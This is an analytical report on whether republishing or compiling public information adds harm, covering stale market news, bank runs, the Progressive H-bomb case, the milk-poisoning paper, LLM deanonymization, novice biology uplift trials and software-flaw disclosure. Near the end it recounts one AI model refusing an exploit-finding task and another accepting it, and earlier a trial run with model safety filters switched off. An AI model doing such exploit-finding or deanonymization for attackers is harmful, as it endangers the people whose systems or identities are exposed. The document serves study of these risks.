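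Investors don't discount stale news enough. When a share's price moved on the day of a stale story, it tended to move back the following week, which suggests that part of the first movement was a mistake. A story worded like earlier ones can still contain a new fact, but a new fact should have changed the price permanently. Individual investors traded more aggressively on news when it was stale. This gives some support to Lewis's view that one should judge novelty by what a relatively uninformed person knows, since here too amateurs seem to have been the ones who mistook old news for new.

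Newspaper stories can move stock prices even when they repeat a widely known fact. Birz (2017), in *Stale Economic News, Media and the Stock Market*, found that stories about the US unemployment rate predicted the next week's movement in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, even though the government had already released the rate and anyone could easily look it up. The movement reversed completely in the week after. Traders can undo this kind of mistake by selling what they bought, but a later correction can't undo a violent crime that a stale story prompted.

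### The bankruptcy that United Airlines had already had

On September 8, 2008, shares in the parent company of United Airlines lost three-quarters of their value in a few minutes because of a 2002 article about the company's bankruptcy filing that year. The article was still on the website of a Florida newspaper. The Los Angeles Times' *United it fell* traces the events to somebody who came across it late one night while looking up airline cancellation policies. The page had no date, so Google's software gave it the current date, as The Register (2008) reported. On the morning of September 8, an employee of a research firm found the article while searching for recent bankruptcies and sent a summary to a Bloomberg news service.

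Carvalho and colleagues reconstructed what followed. The shares had closed at $12.30 on Friday and stood at $11.85 when the employee sent the summary at about 10:53. By 11:00 they had fallen to $3. Nasdaq halted trading at 11:07, and within half an hour Bloomberg had published a denial and a correction. When trading resumed at 12:30 the price was back to around $11.25, but it ended the day at $10.92, 11.2% below Friday's close. Shares in four other big American airlines were down 26% to 32% at their lowest points that morning.

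The United episode is weaker evidence about old news than it looks. Traders sold because they falsely believed that United had just filed for bankruptcy again, so this was not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense. The episode does show that repeating an old fact without its date can create a new false belief, even when the article contains clues to its age. This one mentioned a share price of 97 cents when the shares were trading at about $12.

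The slow recovery is harder to explain. Carvalho and colleagues estimated what the price would have been without the article, using movements in the stock market, airline shares and oil. The actual price did not return to that level until the seventh day, although traders had known since Monday morning that the story was six years old. The economists tested whether the delay came from a change in how easily people could trade the shares, or from the alarm about banks in the week before Lehman Brothers failed, and found no support for either. The mistake may have made airline investors think more about bankruptcy, but this is a guess.

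### What an announcement adds when everyone already knows

Before the market opened on the Monday of the EntreMed story, investors on internet message boards were predicting that a front-page article in a newspaper as influential as the New York Times would send the shares soaring. A trader who had read the Nature paper months earlier would have learned little about cancer from the article, but a lot about what other traders were going to do. Some of that morning's buyers were probably reacting to each other.

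This differs from the effect of attention because it depends on common knowledge, which includes what people know about each other's knowledge. A logic puzzle about muddy children shows how an announcement can matter even if it tells each listener only what they already know.

Two children, Anna and Ben, both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Both are honest and reason perfectly, and each knows this about the other. Their father asks them to say, at the same time, whether they know if they are muddy themselves. Both say no. However often he repeats the question, their answers stay the same. Seeing mud on Ben doesn't help Anna work out whether she is muddy too. Ben would answer "no" whether or not she was, so she learns nothing from his answer either.

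Suppose the father begins by telling them both, aloud, that at least one of them is muddy. Each child can already see mud, so neither learns anything new about foreheads. He asks his question, and both say no as before. But this time Anna can reason that if she were clean, Ben would have seen her clean forehead, realised that he must be the muddy one, and said yes. He said no, so she must be muddy. Ben reasons the same way about Anna, and when their father asks a second time, both say yes.

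Before the announcement, Anna knew that at least one child was muddy, but she did not know that Ben knew it. Her own face might have been clean, in which case Ben would not have seen any mud. After the announcement, she knows that Ben knows, because she saw him hear it. If the father had whispered the same sentence to each child in private, neither could have worked out whether they were muddy, because neither would have known what the other had been told.

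### Why depositors care what other depositors think

Unlike children in a puzzle, real people don't reason perfectly, but a bank run requires much less than that. In the standard model, which the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published in 1983, a bank lends its money out for long periods but promises to repay depositors whenever they ask. *Stablecoins and the Emerging Hybrid Monetary Ecosystems* (2025) explains that depositors therefore have no reason to withdraw if they expect others to stay, but if they expect a run, they should try to get out first, and by doing so they cause the run.

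In a hypothetical example, two firms each have $100 million in a bank, with no deposit insurance. The bank has put the money into bonds that will yield enough to repay both firms with interest if it keeps them for a year, but would fetch only $120 million if it sold them today. The table shows what one firm receives, in millions of dollars.

| | The other firm stays | The other firm withdraws |
|---|---|---|
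| This firm stays | 105 | 20 |
| This firm withdraws | 100 | 60 |

If $x$ is the chance that the other firm withdraws, staying is worth $105 - 85x$ on average and withdrawing is worth $100 - 40x$. Withdrawing is better when

$$100 - 40x > 105 - 85x, \quad \text{that is, when } x > \tfrac{1}{9}.$$

A firm that sees more than about an 11% chance of the other leaving should therefore leave.

If both firms have known about the bonds for months, a front-page story about them contains no news for either, but each can assume that the other has read it and is wondering what to do. If the story raises each firm's estimate of $x$ from 5% to 15%, both will withdraw and the bank will fail, even though neither the bonds nor what anyone knew about them has changed. In the formula for added harm, the number of people who know the fact, $k$, stays the same, while the chance that each of them acts on it,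 $q$, goes up. A modest suspicion is enough to cause this, even without full common knowledge. Deposit insurance works by changing the payoffs. If the government guarantees the $100 million, a firm that stays can never do worse than one that leaves.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served American technology start-ups. At the end of 2022, about 94% of its deposits were uninsured, according to the Federal Reserve's *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*. It had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose during 2022. These losses were "unrealised", meaning the bank would take them only if it sold the bonds.

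Anyone could have read about Silicon Valley Bank's losses. In its report for September 2022, the bank's parent company, SVB Financial Group (2022), listed one group of securities that had cost $29.5 billion and was now worth $26.7 billion. The loss on the bonds it meant to keep was much bigger. On February 22, 2023, the Financial Times described an unrealised loss of $15 billion on that $91 billion portfolio, in a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *The Financial Times, Two Weeks Ago* (2023). The bank's equity, which protects depositors from losses, was only $16 billion in the annual accounts it published two days later, as the accountancy body ICAEW reports. William Martin, a short seller (an investor who bets that a share price will fall), had been warning his Twitter followers for almost two months, according to Lee's *For nearly 2 months, a short seller was warning on Twitter* (2023).

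Few people acted on any of this. On March 1, 23 of the 24 analysts who covered the company still rated its shares "buy" or "hold". On March 8, the bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion from investors. Depositors took out more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to ask for over $100 billion more on March 10. Regulators closed the bank that morning.

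It is hard to attribute the collapse to old news alone, because the March 8 announcement contained new information that the bank had taken some of the losses and needed money. Another bank, Silvergate, said the same day that it would close. The bank's problems were also serious, so depositors had reason to leave. What happened at other banks that month is better evidence.

In *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024) used confidential payment records to identify 22 banks that suffered runs. Weaker banks were more likely to suffer one, but nine of the 22 were not in the worst tenth of banks on any of four measures of financial health, and 37 banks that were in the worst tenth on two or more measures had no run. About 7.6% of banks listed on the stock market suffered a run, against 1% of unlisted banks, and the gap hardly changed after the economists allowed for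 size and finances. They attribute the gap to public signals, since every depositor can see a share price fall and knows that the others can too. Listed banks may also have more watchful depositors, an explanation that would be difficult to rule out.

In *Investor Attention to Bank Risk During the Spring 2023 Bank Run* (2025), Fischl-Lanzoni, Hiti and Sarkar measured how strongly each bank's share price moved with those of banks that had many uninsured deposits or large bond losses. Before March 2023 there was no sign that shareholders cared about either risk, although the figures had been public for months. During the run they became sensitive to these risks at fewer than a third of banks. The banks' finances in late 2022 did little to predict which ones, and the number of news articles about a bank was a better predictor. *Reading the Panic* (2025), a post about the same research on the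 New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, concludes that news coverage, "even when stale", seems to have worked as "a coordination device".

That conclusion goes slightly beyond the data. The researchers counted articles without checking whether they contained new information, and they acknowledge that the coverage may have reflected real problems that the balance sheets did not show. They also point to a benefit of inattention: because investors worried about only a few banks, the panic did not spread to all the others with similar weaknesses.

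### What social media contributed

In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023) measured how much people had tweeted about each bank before the run, so that the panic itself could not inflate the figures. Banks with a lot of earlier Twitter discussion lost an estimated 4.3 percentage points more of their stock-market value during the run, according to the August 2025 revision. The estimate was 6.6 points in a June 2023 draft. Twitter exposure did the most damage at banks that already had the usual weaknesses, and also predicted larger withdrawals of deposits.

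The revision also changed the finding about tone. The draft had found that tweets with a negative tone pushed share prices down within minutes. In the later version, the amount of attention makes a run worse, particularly when people retweet a message widely, but negative tone does not. Common knowledge could explain this, because someone who sees that thousands of people have shared a warning knows that thousands have seen it. But a widely shared warning also reaches more people, and the data can't separate the two effects. Users never went back to most of the older tweets, but the ones they did revive spread rapidly once the run had begun.

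Christoph Schiller, one of the researchers, told Axios in *Twitter fueled run on Silicon Valley Bank, new paper finds* (2023) that experts used to discuss what would happen if depositors could truly coordinate, which had been difficult. There are reasons not to overstate Twitter's role. Cipriani and colleagues found that a few very large depositors drove the runs, with almost no sign of ordinary customers joining in, and a handful of investment firms can coordinate by telephone. They also cite an observation that electronic transfers have made fast runs possible since at least 1984, when depositors fled the bank Continental Illinois. Falling share prices are also an imperfect guide to withdrawals, since only nine of the 30 banks whose shares lost more than 20% suffered a run.

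### Lone attackers and crowds

Someone who plans to act alone gains nothing when a fact he already has in mind becomes common knowledge, and it may hurt him if defenders now have it in mind too. Only the evidence on attention applies to him, and the size of the market reactions probably overstates the danger. Buying a share is legal and takes a few seconds, unlike carrying out an attack. Part of the rise in EntreMed's price also came from people betting on what others would do, which doesn't apply to someone acting alone.

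In one respect, though, the risk from publicity is probably greater than these market cases suggest. Many investors missed or ignored the facts about EntreMed and Silicon Valley Bank for months, even though they had money at stake and the facts were in places where investors look. An attacker with no training and no journal subscriptions is likely to have missed much more, so he can learn more from a front-page story.

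Crowds are more like depositors. Someone who loots a shop alone will probably be arrested, but most people in a crowd of several hundred looters won't be. Everyone in a city may know that the police are on strike and still stay at home because they expect everyone else to. If the strike is then broadcast, they learn nothing new about the police, but each of them has a reason to expect others to join in the looting. The same mechanism can do good, since people who privately detest a dictator may dare to protest only once they know that their neighbours feel the same and are ready to come out too.

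The effect should be strongest among large numbers of strangers, who have no other way to find out what the rest are thinking. A small group of conspirators can talk to each other. Al-Zawahiri could establish common knowledge with Atif by writing him a letter, so he didn't need American television for that. If the warnings helped al-Qaeda, they did so by drawing its attention.

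## Putting scattered public facts together

An attacker who has chosen an option still has to learn how to carry it out. The public material on a technical subject is usually scattered across articles, textbooks, court filings and rumours, much of it irrelevant and some of it wrong. Someone who sorts through this material and publishes the useful parts reveals no secrets, but may do most of the research the attacker would otherwise have to do. Showing that each fact was already on the internet therefore doesn't show that publishing them together is harmless.

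### What a compiler adds

Suppose a woman announces on one website when she is going on holiday, sells a bicycle from her home address on another, and complains on a third that her burglar alarm has stopped working. No single post is much use to a burglar. Anyone who copies all three onto one page saves the burglar the search. If the compiler also checks that the accounts belong to the same woman, the burglar won't go to the wrong house because of a shared name. The page also reveals that the posts are useful in combination, which few people would guess from an advertisement for a bicycle. And if the compiler never found the address, a burglar can see from the page that only the address is missing.

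How much this helps depends on which pieces were hard to get. Suppose a project requires $n$ facts, and let $f_i$ be the chance that a would-be attacker finds and understands fact $i$. If these chances are independent, the chance of having the complete set is

$$F = f_1 \times f_2 \times \dots \times f_n.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker needs five facts. The attacker has an 80% chance of finding each of the first four, but only a 1% chance of finding the fifth, which is obscure. The chance of finding all five is about 0.4%. Publishing a compilation of the four easy facts raises that chance to only 1%, while publishing the fifth fact alone raises it to 41%.

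Lewis and colleagues reach the same conclusion without algebra. They write that when a risk requires several pieces of information, the pieces that are hardest to discover are the most hazardous, and each piece is less hazardous when more of the others are unknown. They add that the hardest piece may be tacit knowledge, the practical skills that scientists learn in the lab and seldom write down, rather than a research result. Even a thorough compilation of published papers will leave out that knowledge.

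A compilation can be dangerous even when each fact in it is easy to find. If a project needs ten facts and an attacker has a 50% chance of finding each, independently of the others, the chance of finding all ten is about one in 1,000. A page that lists them gives all ten to every reader. This result depends heavily on independence, though, and someone good at finding one fact is usually good at finding the next. In the extreme case, half of all attackers find all ten facts and the other half find none, so the compilation only doubles the number who have the full set. A compilation of easily found facts therefore adds most when its readers would each have missed different ones.

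### The hydrogen bomb article

The best-known legal dispute about compiling public information began in March 1979, when the US government asked a federal judge in Wisconsin to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine, from publishing "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". The writer, Howard Morland, said he had worked from public sources. He and his editor wanted to show that secrecy was not protecting the country and that citizens needed the information to debate nuclear weapons.

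The opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) describes two arguments the government made against publishing Howard Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb. The first was that officials could restrict even public information if it became dangerous when "drawn together, synthesized and collated". The second was that the article contained a core of information that nobody had published before. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had written publicly about the hydrogen bomb, supported the second argument in a sworn statement. The defendants replied that any diligent seeker could find what Morland had found, and that other countries already had the information or could get it.

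On March 26 Judge Robert Warren granted an injunction. He did not rest his decision on compilation alone, because he had found ideas in the article that he could not find in the public literature. He also wrote that even if some of the information was public, a court had to recognise the skill Morland had needed to tell relevant information from irrelevant, ask the right questions and make the right guesses. Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country to move faster, as "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys", though he did not think it would let anybody build a bomb in a basement. To show that experts go down blind alleys too, he gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who overlooked an elementary point about nuclear chain reactions, an oversight that no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

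Warren's other evidence was weaker. He observed that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test, and took this as a sign that the information was harder to get than the defendants said. But he also said that a country needs a large, sophisticated industry and a team of talented scientists to make one, so the small number could reflect expense or a decision not to try.

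In June the defendants asked Warren to lift the injunction. They had discovered that government reports on the same subject had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos Scientific Library for several years because officials had declassified them by mistake. They also pointed to newspaper and magazine articles that touched on the disputed ideas. In his second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Warren admitted that he could not tell whether foreign scientists or spies had read the reports. He dismissed the articles as speculation, writing that specifying the essential ideas was markedly different from "merely mentioning numerous concepts that may or may not be important". His distinction describes well what selection adds, since a list that mixes the right answer with a dozen wrong ones is far less useful than the right answer alone.

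The defence also answered this point, in a sworn statement in the magazine's archive, *The United States vs. The Progressive*. The statement says that independent experts might well conclude that many competent scientists could have worked out the same ideas from public documents. It also says that the basic "secret" takes up eleven lines of the manuscript. If that is right, nearly all of the dispute was about one piece that was hard to work out, and the rest of Morland's compilation mattered little.

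No higher court settled the question. In September the Madison Press Connection, a Wisconsin newspaper, printed a letter on the subject, and the government dropped its case a day later. The magazine published Morland's article that November, according to MTSU's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979) reported that officials suspected sympathetic scientists at government laboratories of helping the writers, who insisted that they had used only public information. If the officials were right, the article was partly a leak and is poor evidence of what an outsider can do with public information alone. No one has shown that a country built a bomb sooner because of the article, although a government that had done so would have little reason to disclose it.

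### When officials may classify a compilation

The idea behind the government's compilation argument is now an explicit rule. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if it "reveals an additional association or relationship" that qualifies for secrecy and that the separate items do not reveal. The order applies only to information that the US government owns, produces or controls, so it does not stop a reporter or a foreign intelligence service from making the same compilation out of newspapers. The Atomic Energy Act, which the government used against *The Progressive*, is unusual in applying to private citizens.

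Some classification specialists think the rule is a mistake. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter first published in 1992 in a journal for people who manage official secrets, argues this in detail. It compares a secret to a picture cut into jigsaw pieces. If the picture is secret, at least one piece must be secret too, because otherwise an adversary could collect the pieces and put them together. So if a compilation of unclassified facts reveals a secret, someone wrongly left a key piece unclassified, and the remedy is to protect that piece. On this view, officials who classify the compilation but leave every piece in the open gain no security and lose credibility. A Pentagon committee had already complained in 1956 that classifying such compilations was an attempt "to do the impossible".

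The chapter also contains a less persuasive argument, that releasing any number of unclassified items does no damage because releasing each one does none by definition. This assumes that the total damage is the sum of the damage from each item, which isn't true when an attacker needs the whole set. Each of the woman's three posts does her almost no harm until somebody reads it with the others.

The author does allow officials to classify a compilation when an expert has added something substantive, such as selecting the reliable facts or commenting on their accuracy, and that addition is secret by itself or becomes secret in combination. Effort alone isn't enough, because a clerk can spend months copying public records without adding any knowledge, and an adversary could have the same copying done.

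American courts have been more willing to accept the official rule. In a case that ended in 1982, a reporter asked the US Army for the readiness ratings of all 168 of its major combat units. Under an army regulation at the time, the ratings for any single unit were unclassified. A trial court ordered the release of all the ratings, reasoning that 168 people could each have asked for one unit's ratings. The Army replied that it would have noticed such a scheme early and refused. An appeals court sided with the Army, which had meanwhile rewritten its regulation to make the individual ratings secret too, in line with the jigsaw argument.

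Much of this disagreement depends on who is collecting the pieces. The chapter's advice to officials is to assume that every reader is highly qualified and knows everything already published on the subject. That makes sense if they are worried about a major power's intelligence service. Lewis's opposite advice, to assume a relatively uninformed reader, makes more sense when the likely attackers are amateurs.

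### The milk paper

Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University wrote the 2005 article that Bruce Alberts defended by pointing to a simple Google search. They used a mathematical model to estimate how many people would fall ill if terrorists poisoned part of the US milk supply, and how much various precautions would help. Wein had also described the danger in the New York Times that May. *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* was about to publish the article when Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the US health department, asked the journal not to, calling the paper a "road map for terrorists".

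The objection came late, since Wein had briefed senior officials and the dairy industry the previous autumn, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Shows How Terrorists Could Use Milk to Kill*. When the officials did not follow up, he assumed they had decided that everything in the article was already public. The Academy held the paper back for about a month, met the officials, and published it in late June. Check (2005) reported in *Bioterror paper gets online* that the journal made no substantive changes.

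According to CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds*, Alberts argued that the information was already available. He also expected publication to help by putting pressure on companies that had not adopted the government's food protection guidelines, many of which were voluntary. A health department spokesman answered that the consequences could be dire and that the department, not the Academy, would have to deal with them.

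Alberts's point about Google applies to the separate facts, but the paper's contribution was to combine them. Its model showed how the parts of a supply chain affect one another and which weaknesses matter most, which a reader couldn't have found with a search engine in 2005. This doesn't mean Alberts was wrong to publish, since dairies and regulators could use the same ranking to decide which precautions to pay for first, and they had the means to act on it.

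In the Institute of Medicine's *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* (2006), Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association complained that the debate too often ends when somebody says "there is nothing new here that terrorists don't already know". He wanted people to think of terrorists more broadly, to include misguided or mentally ill citizens. Yet he also wrote that the scenario was not new, since the government had considered it in the 1950s and the US Food and Drug Administration had raised it with the industry in 2002. Both points can be true, because a danger familiar to a few officials and dairy executives was not widely known until the story appeared in more than 500 newspapers. However, Detlefsen had a commercial interest in silence, and he said openly that he feared alarmed customers would stop buying milk.

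His most interesting criticism is that the compilation was wrong. Wein had relied on published research about other foods for one point that strongly affected the number of casualties, because the studies that used milk itself were not publicly available. Those unpublished studies were more reassuring. The dairy industry had also improved its processing since 2001, which the Academy learned only when it met the officials. Someone who compiles only public sources will miss what those sources leave out, and can mislead both attackers and defenders as a result.

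Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons specialist at the University of Maryland, doubted in the same volume that terrorists could obtain the poison as easily as the model assumed. If he was right, the paper left out the hardest step, and the information it gave would have raised an amateur's chance of success very little. No such attack is known to have happened in the two decades since, but this is weak evidence because such an attack is so unlikely.

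### Practical obscurity

Most people have more reason to worry about compilations of facts about themselves than about other compilations. Lawyers say that a fact has practical obscurity when anyone may look it up but doing so takes so much trouble that hardly anyone does. The phrase became well known through the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A CBS correspondent and a press organisation had asked the FBI for the criminal record, if any, of Charles Medico. A state commission had described his family's company as dominated by organised crime, and the company had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The journalists wanted only what was already "matters of public record", such as arrests and convictions, and argued that Medico could have almost no privacy interest in a list of public events.

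The court ruled against them. It saw a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. The FBI kept such summaries on more than 24 million people, and 47 of the 50 states restricted access to their own versions, even though the individual events were public. The justices also noted that if the summaries had been freely available, nobody would have needed to request one. The same test can be applied to other claims that information is already public, because people who go to some trouble to get a compilation evidently don't think they already have what is in it.

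The test can show that a compilation has value, but it doesn't show that the compilation does harm. Obscurity can also protect people who deserve scrutiny. The court accepted that the public had some reason to be curious about Medico, an officer of a company accused of getting defence contracts corruptly. But it held that the freedom of information law exists to expose the conduct of government, and that the public would learn nothing about that from his record.

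Practical obscurity depends on how much effort searching takes, and language models are greatly reducing that effort. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built an agent that identified people behind pseudonymous accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, and people who had taken part in anonymised interviews about AI. It used only their profiles and conversations, and did work that would take a human investigator hours. Earlier work of this kind needed structured data, such as lists of film ratings, but this system can use ordinary writing from any website. The researchers conclude that the practical obscurity protecting pseudonymous users "no longer holds".

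If an investigator needs four hours per account, 10,000 accounts would take about 20 years of full-time work, so until recently only people who had attracted someone's particular interest were at risk. A blackmailer or a repressive government can now investigate every account. The posts are no more public than they were before, and each writer may have been careful not to reveal much in any single post.

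The researchers report high precision, meaning that the agent is usually right when it names someone, but a system can have high precision and still fail to name many people. One of their tests split a single person's Reddit history in two and matched the halves, which is probably easier than linking two accounts that someone has deliberately kept separate.

### Trials of language models against internet search

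A language model can also compile technical knowledge. It has learned from an enormous amount of text, much of it public, and will select, arrange and explain the parts a user asks for. If anyone could already find and use public information, giving a model to someone with internet access should make little difference. Researchers have tested this in biology by comparing novices who have only the internet with novices who also have language models.

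RAND and OpenAI published early studies of this kind in 2024. The studies tested planning and finding information rather than laboratory work, and used models that are long obsolete. Two studies from February 2026 are more informative, and at first sight they contradict each other.

Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biosecurity problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 2.63 to 6.87. Experts using the internet had scores on four of the sets, and the novices with models beat them on three.

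The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and language models. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants used harmless materials to work through tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had objectives and an equipped laboratory, but no instructions or teacher. The models were the best then available from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off.

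The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The risk ratio in the table is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them, so 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Internet and models | Internet only | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
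| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |

The P values give the chance of an advantage at least this large if the models made no difference. In the table, only the result for regular attenders has a P value below the usual threshold of 0.05, and it is less reliable than it looks because leaving people out after a trial has begun can make the groups less comparable. There were other signs of a modest benefit. People with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers also devised an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

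Tacit knowledge could explain the difference between the studies, if it is the hardest part of laboratory work. A model can explain how to keep cells alive, but a novice still has to recognise healthy cells and avoid contaminating them. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show how to do the physical steps. Errors were another obstacle. On the DNA task, the models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and a novice had no way of telling. Removing errors is one of the main things a person does when compiling information well, and the models failed to do it here, though better models should make fewer errors.

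### What the null result does and does not show

The laboratory trial gives some support to the argument that the information is already public. Novices who could have a model compile public knowledge on demand did not do dramatically better than people who had to search for themselves. If models had made success on these tasks ten times as likely, the trial would almost certainly have shown it.

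The trial by Hong and colleagues could easily have missed a smaller effect. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The interval for the main result runs from roughly a quarter of the internet-only success rate to more than two and a half times that rate, so the null result is too imprecise to establish that compilation adds nothing.

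In the internet-only group, 71 of the 76 participants did not complete the core tasks, even though they had eight weeks, a laboratory and everything that search engines, textbooks and videos could offer. Something that closed this gap between having public information and being able to use it could add a great deal of harm, even if it contained no new facts. Mid-2025 language models did not close it. A guide that an expert had written and checked might do better, but the trial did not test one. Participants had to ask the models the right questions to get what they needed. In Zhang's study, models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

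The trial has other limits as evidence about attackers. The researchers told everyone what to make, so they did not measure the effect of drawing someone's attention to an idea. They also provided the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. And an average over 153 people is weak evidence about the most capable person in a population of thousands, who may be the only one who matters.

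The age of the models is probably the biggest limitation. Most of those in the laboratory trial date from the first half of 2025 and are now several generations old, and the researchers warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Sterile technique will still take practice, whatever the model, but work done entirely on a computer, including most attacks on software, has no such barrier. The fourfold gain in accuracy is the better guide for that kind of work.

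## How attackers use public notices of software flaws

An attack on software needs no laboratory, so an attacker who learns where a program's flaw is may have little work left to do. Software makers must often announce flaws so that customers know to install the repair, but attackers read the announcements too. Security companies log attempted attacks by date, so researchers can track the attempts that follow an announcement.

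### From a flaw to an attack

Usually a researcher finds the flaw and reports it privately to the vendor, the company or group of volunteers that maintains the program. The vendor writes a repair, called a patch, and releases it with a public notice that lists the affected versions and the severity of the flaw. Attackers can then work out an exploit, a way of taking advantage of the flaw, and use it against people who haven't installed the patch. If attackers work out an exploit before the vendor has a patch, engineers call the flaw a zero-day, because the vendor has had zero days to fix it.

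In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, including those of other companies, has one of the best-known deadlines, which is 90 days (Google Project Zero, 2019). If a patch comes out in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users can install the patch. Otherwise it publishes at the deadline, or up to 14 days later if a patch is nearly ready. When attackers are already using a flaw, the vendor gets only seven days.

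Open-source software provides a nearly pure test of the attention hazard. Anyone can read the code, so a flaw is in public view as soon as the code is published, sometimes years before anyone recognises it. This is the situation the already-public argument describes, and a notice adds little except to show people where the flaw is. A patch can also reveal the flaw, because it shows which lines the maintainers changed. Project Zero considers a public patch to source code usually equivalent to public disclosure, even if it isn't marked as a security fix, because attackers have good reason to study changes to popular programs.

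### Attack records before and after a notice

In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş used records of when 11 million computers had downloaded particular files. They looked up when malicious files that exploited publicly documented flaws had first appeared. If a file had appeared before the public notice of the flaw, someone had used it in a zero-day attack, which exploits a flaw before it is publicly disclosed. They found 18 such flaws, 11 of which had not previously been linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks had gone on for 312 days on average before the notices. Afterward, the volume of attacks increased by a factor of up to 100,000.

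These numbers support both sides of the argument. Some attackers had known about the flaws for most of a year, so silence was not protecting their victims. But the huge increase in attacks after disclosure suggests that most attackers had not known about the flaws before.

The increase is hard to interpret, however. "Up to" describes the most extreme case. A vendor may learn of a zero-day because attacks have become common enough for someone to detect, so part of the rise could have begun before the notice. Attackers who expect a patch also have a reason to use their exploit as widely as they can before it loses its value. The study covered only flaws that attackers did exploit, so it doesn't show how many notices led to no attacks.

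The number of attempted attacks is also a poor measure of harm. Suppose a spy agency uses a flaw to break into ten ministries. After a public notice of the flaw, criminals make 100,000 attempts to exploit it, and 99.9% fail because the targets have installed the patch. Attempts have risen ten-thousandfold, but successful break-ins have risen only tenfold, to 100, and the ten ministries may still have suffered the worst losses.

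*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham, 2015) compared flaws that the finder immediately published in full with flaws disclosed through limited channels, which give the vendor time to prepare. It measured attacks using alerts from companies' intrusion detection systems. Full disclosure made attacks begin sooner, spread faster and reach more of the possible targets. It did not change the total volume of attacks, but they came earlier in the life of the flaw.

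The effect was larger in periods when researchers reported many flaws at once. Mitra and Ransbotham thought attackers might focus on these periods because defenders were overstretched.

Serious flaws attract both notices and attacks, which complicates this comparison. An easily exploited flaw in a popular program appeals both to researchers who want publicity and to criminals who want victims. If researchers tend to publish such flaws in full, full disclosure will look dangerous even if it has no effect. Statistical adjustments can account for recorded differences, such as severity scores, but not for unrecorded ones. The limited channels also ended in a public notice, so the results concern the timing and completeness of disclosure, not what would happen if nobody ever announced a flaw.

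### The rumour argument

These studies are now out of date, because they describe attackers who had to build each exploit largely by hand. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the compiler for the programming language OCaml, argued that a rumour of a flaw is enough for AI agents to find it.

*Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's account of developers on an OCaml project sharing a patch for discussion. Such a discussion normally takes a few days, and Madhavapeddy considered a release within a week or two reasonable. But within about ten minutes, his website was receiving probes for the flaw. He concluded that automated tools were monitoring public code.

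He then tried it himself. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his report that his own agents could find the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about". One AI model refused the task, but another accepted it. He could therefore have attacked other people's systems well before the patch was public.

The test with his own agents is better evidence than the ten-minute gap, which could be partly coincidence because public websites receive automated probes all the time. Coincidence can't explain the agents' success, but the test concerns only one flaw, and someone who already knows the answer may give a more useful hint than a real rumour would.

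The faster agents can find flaws, the less an attacker needs a hint about where to look inside a program, but a hint about which program to search can still save him years. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a program has 2,000 parts and an agent needs half an hour to check each. An attacker with 100 agents can check the whole program in ten hours, and a rumour that narrows the search to 20 parts cuts this to half an hour. But checking all 10,000 programs he could attack would take more than 11 years, and the rumour also tells him which one to start with.

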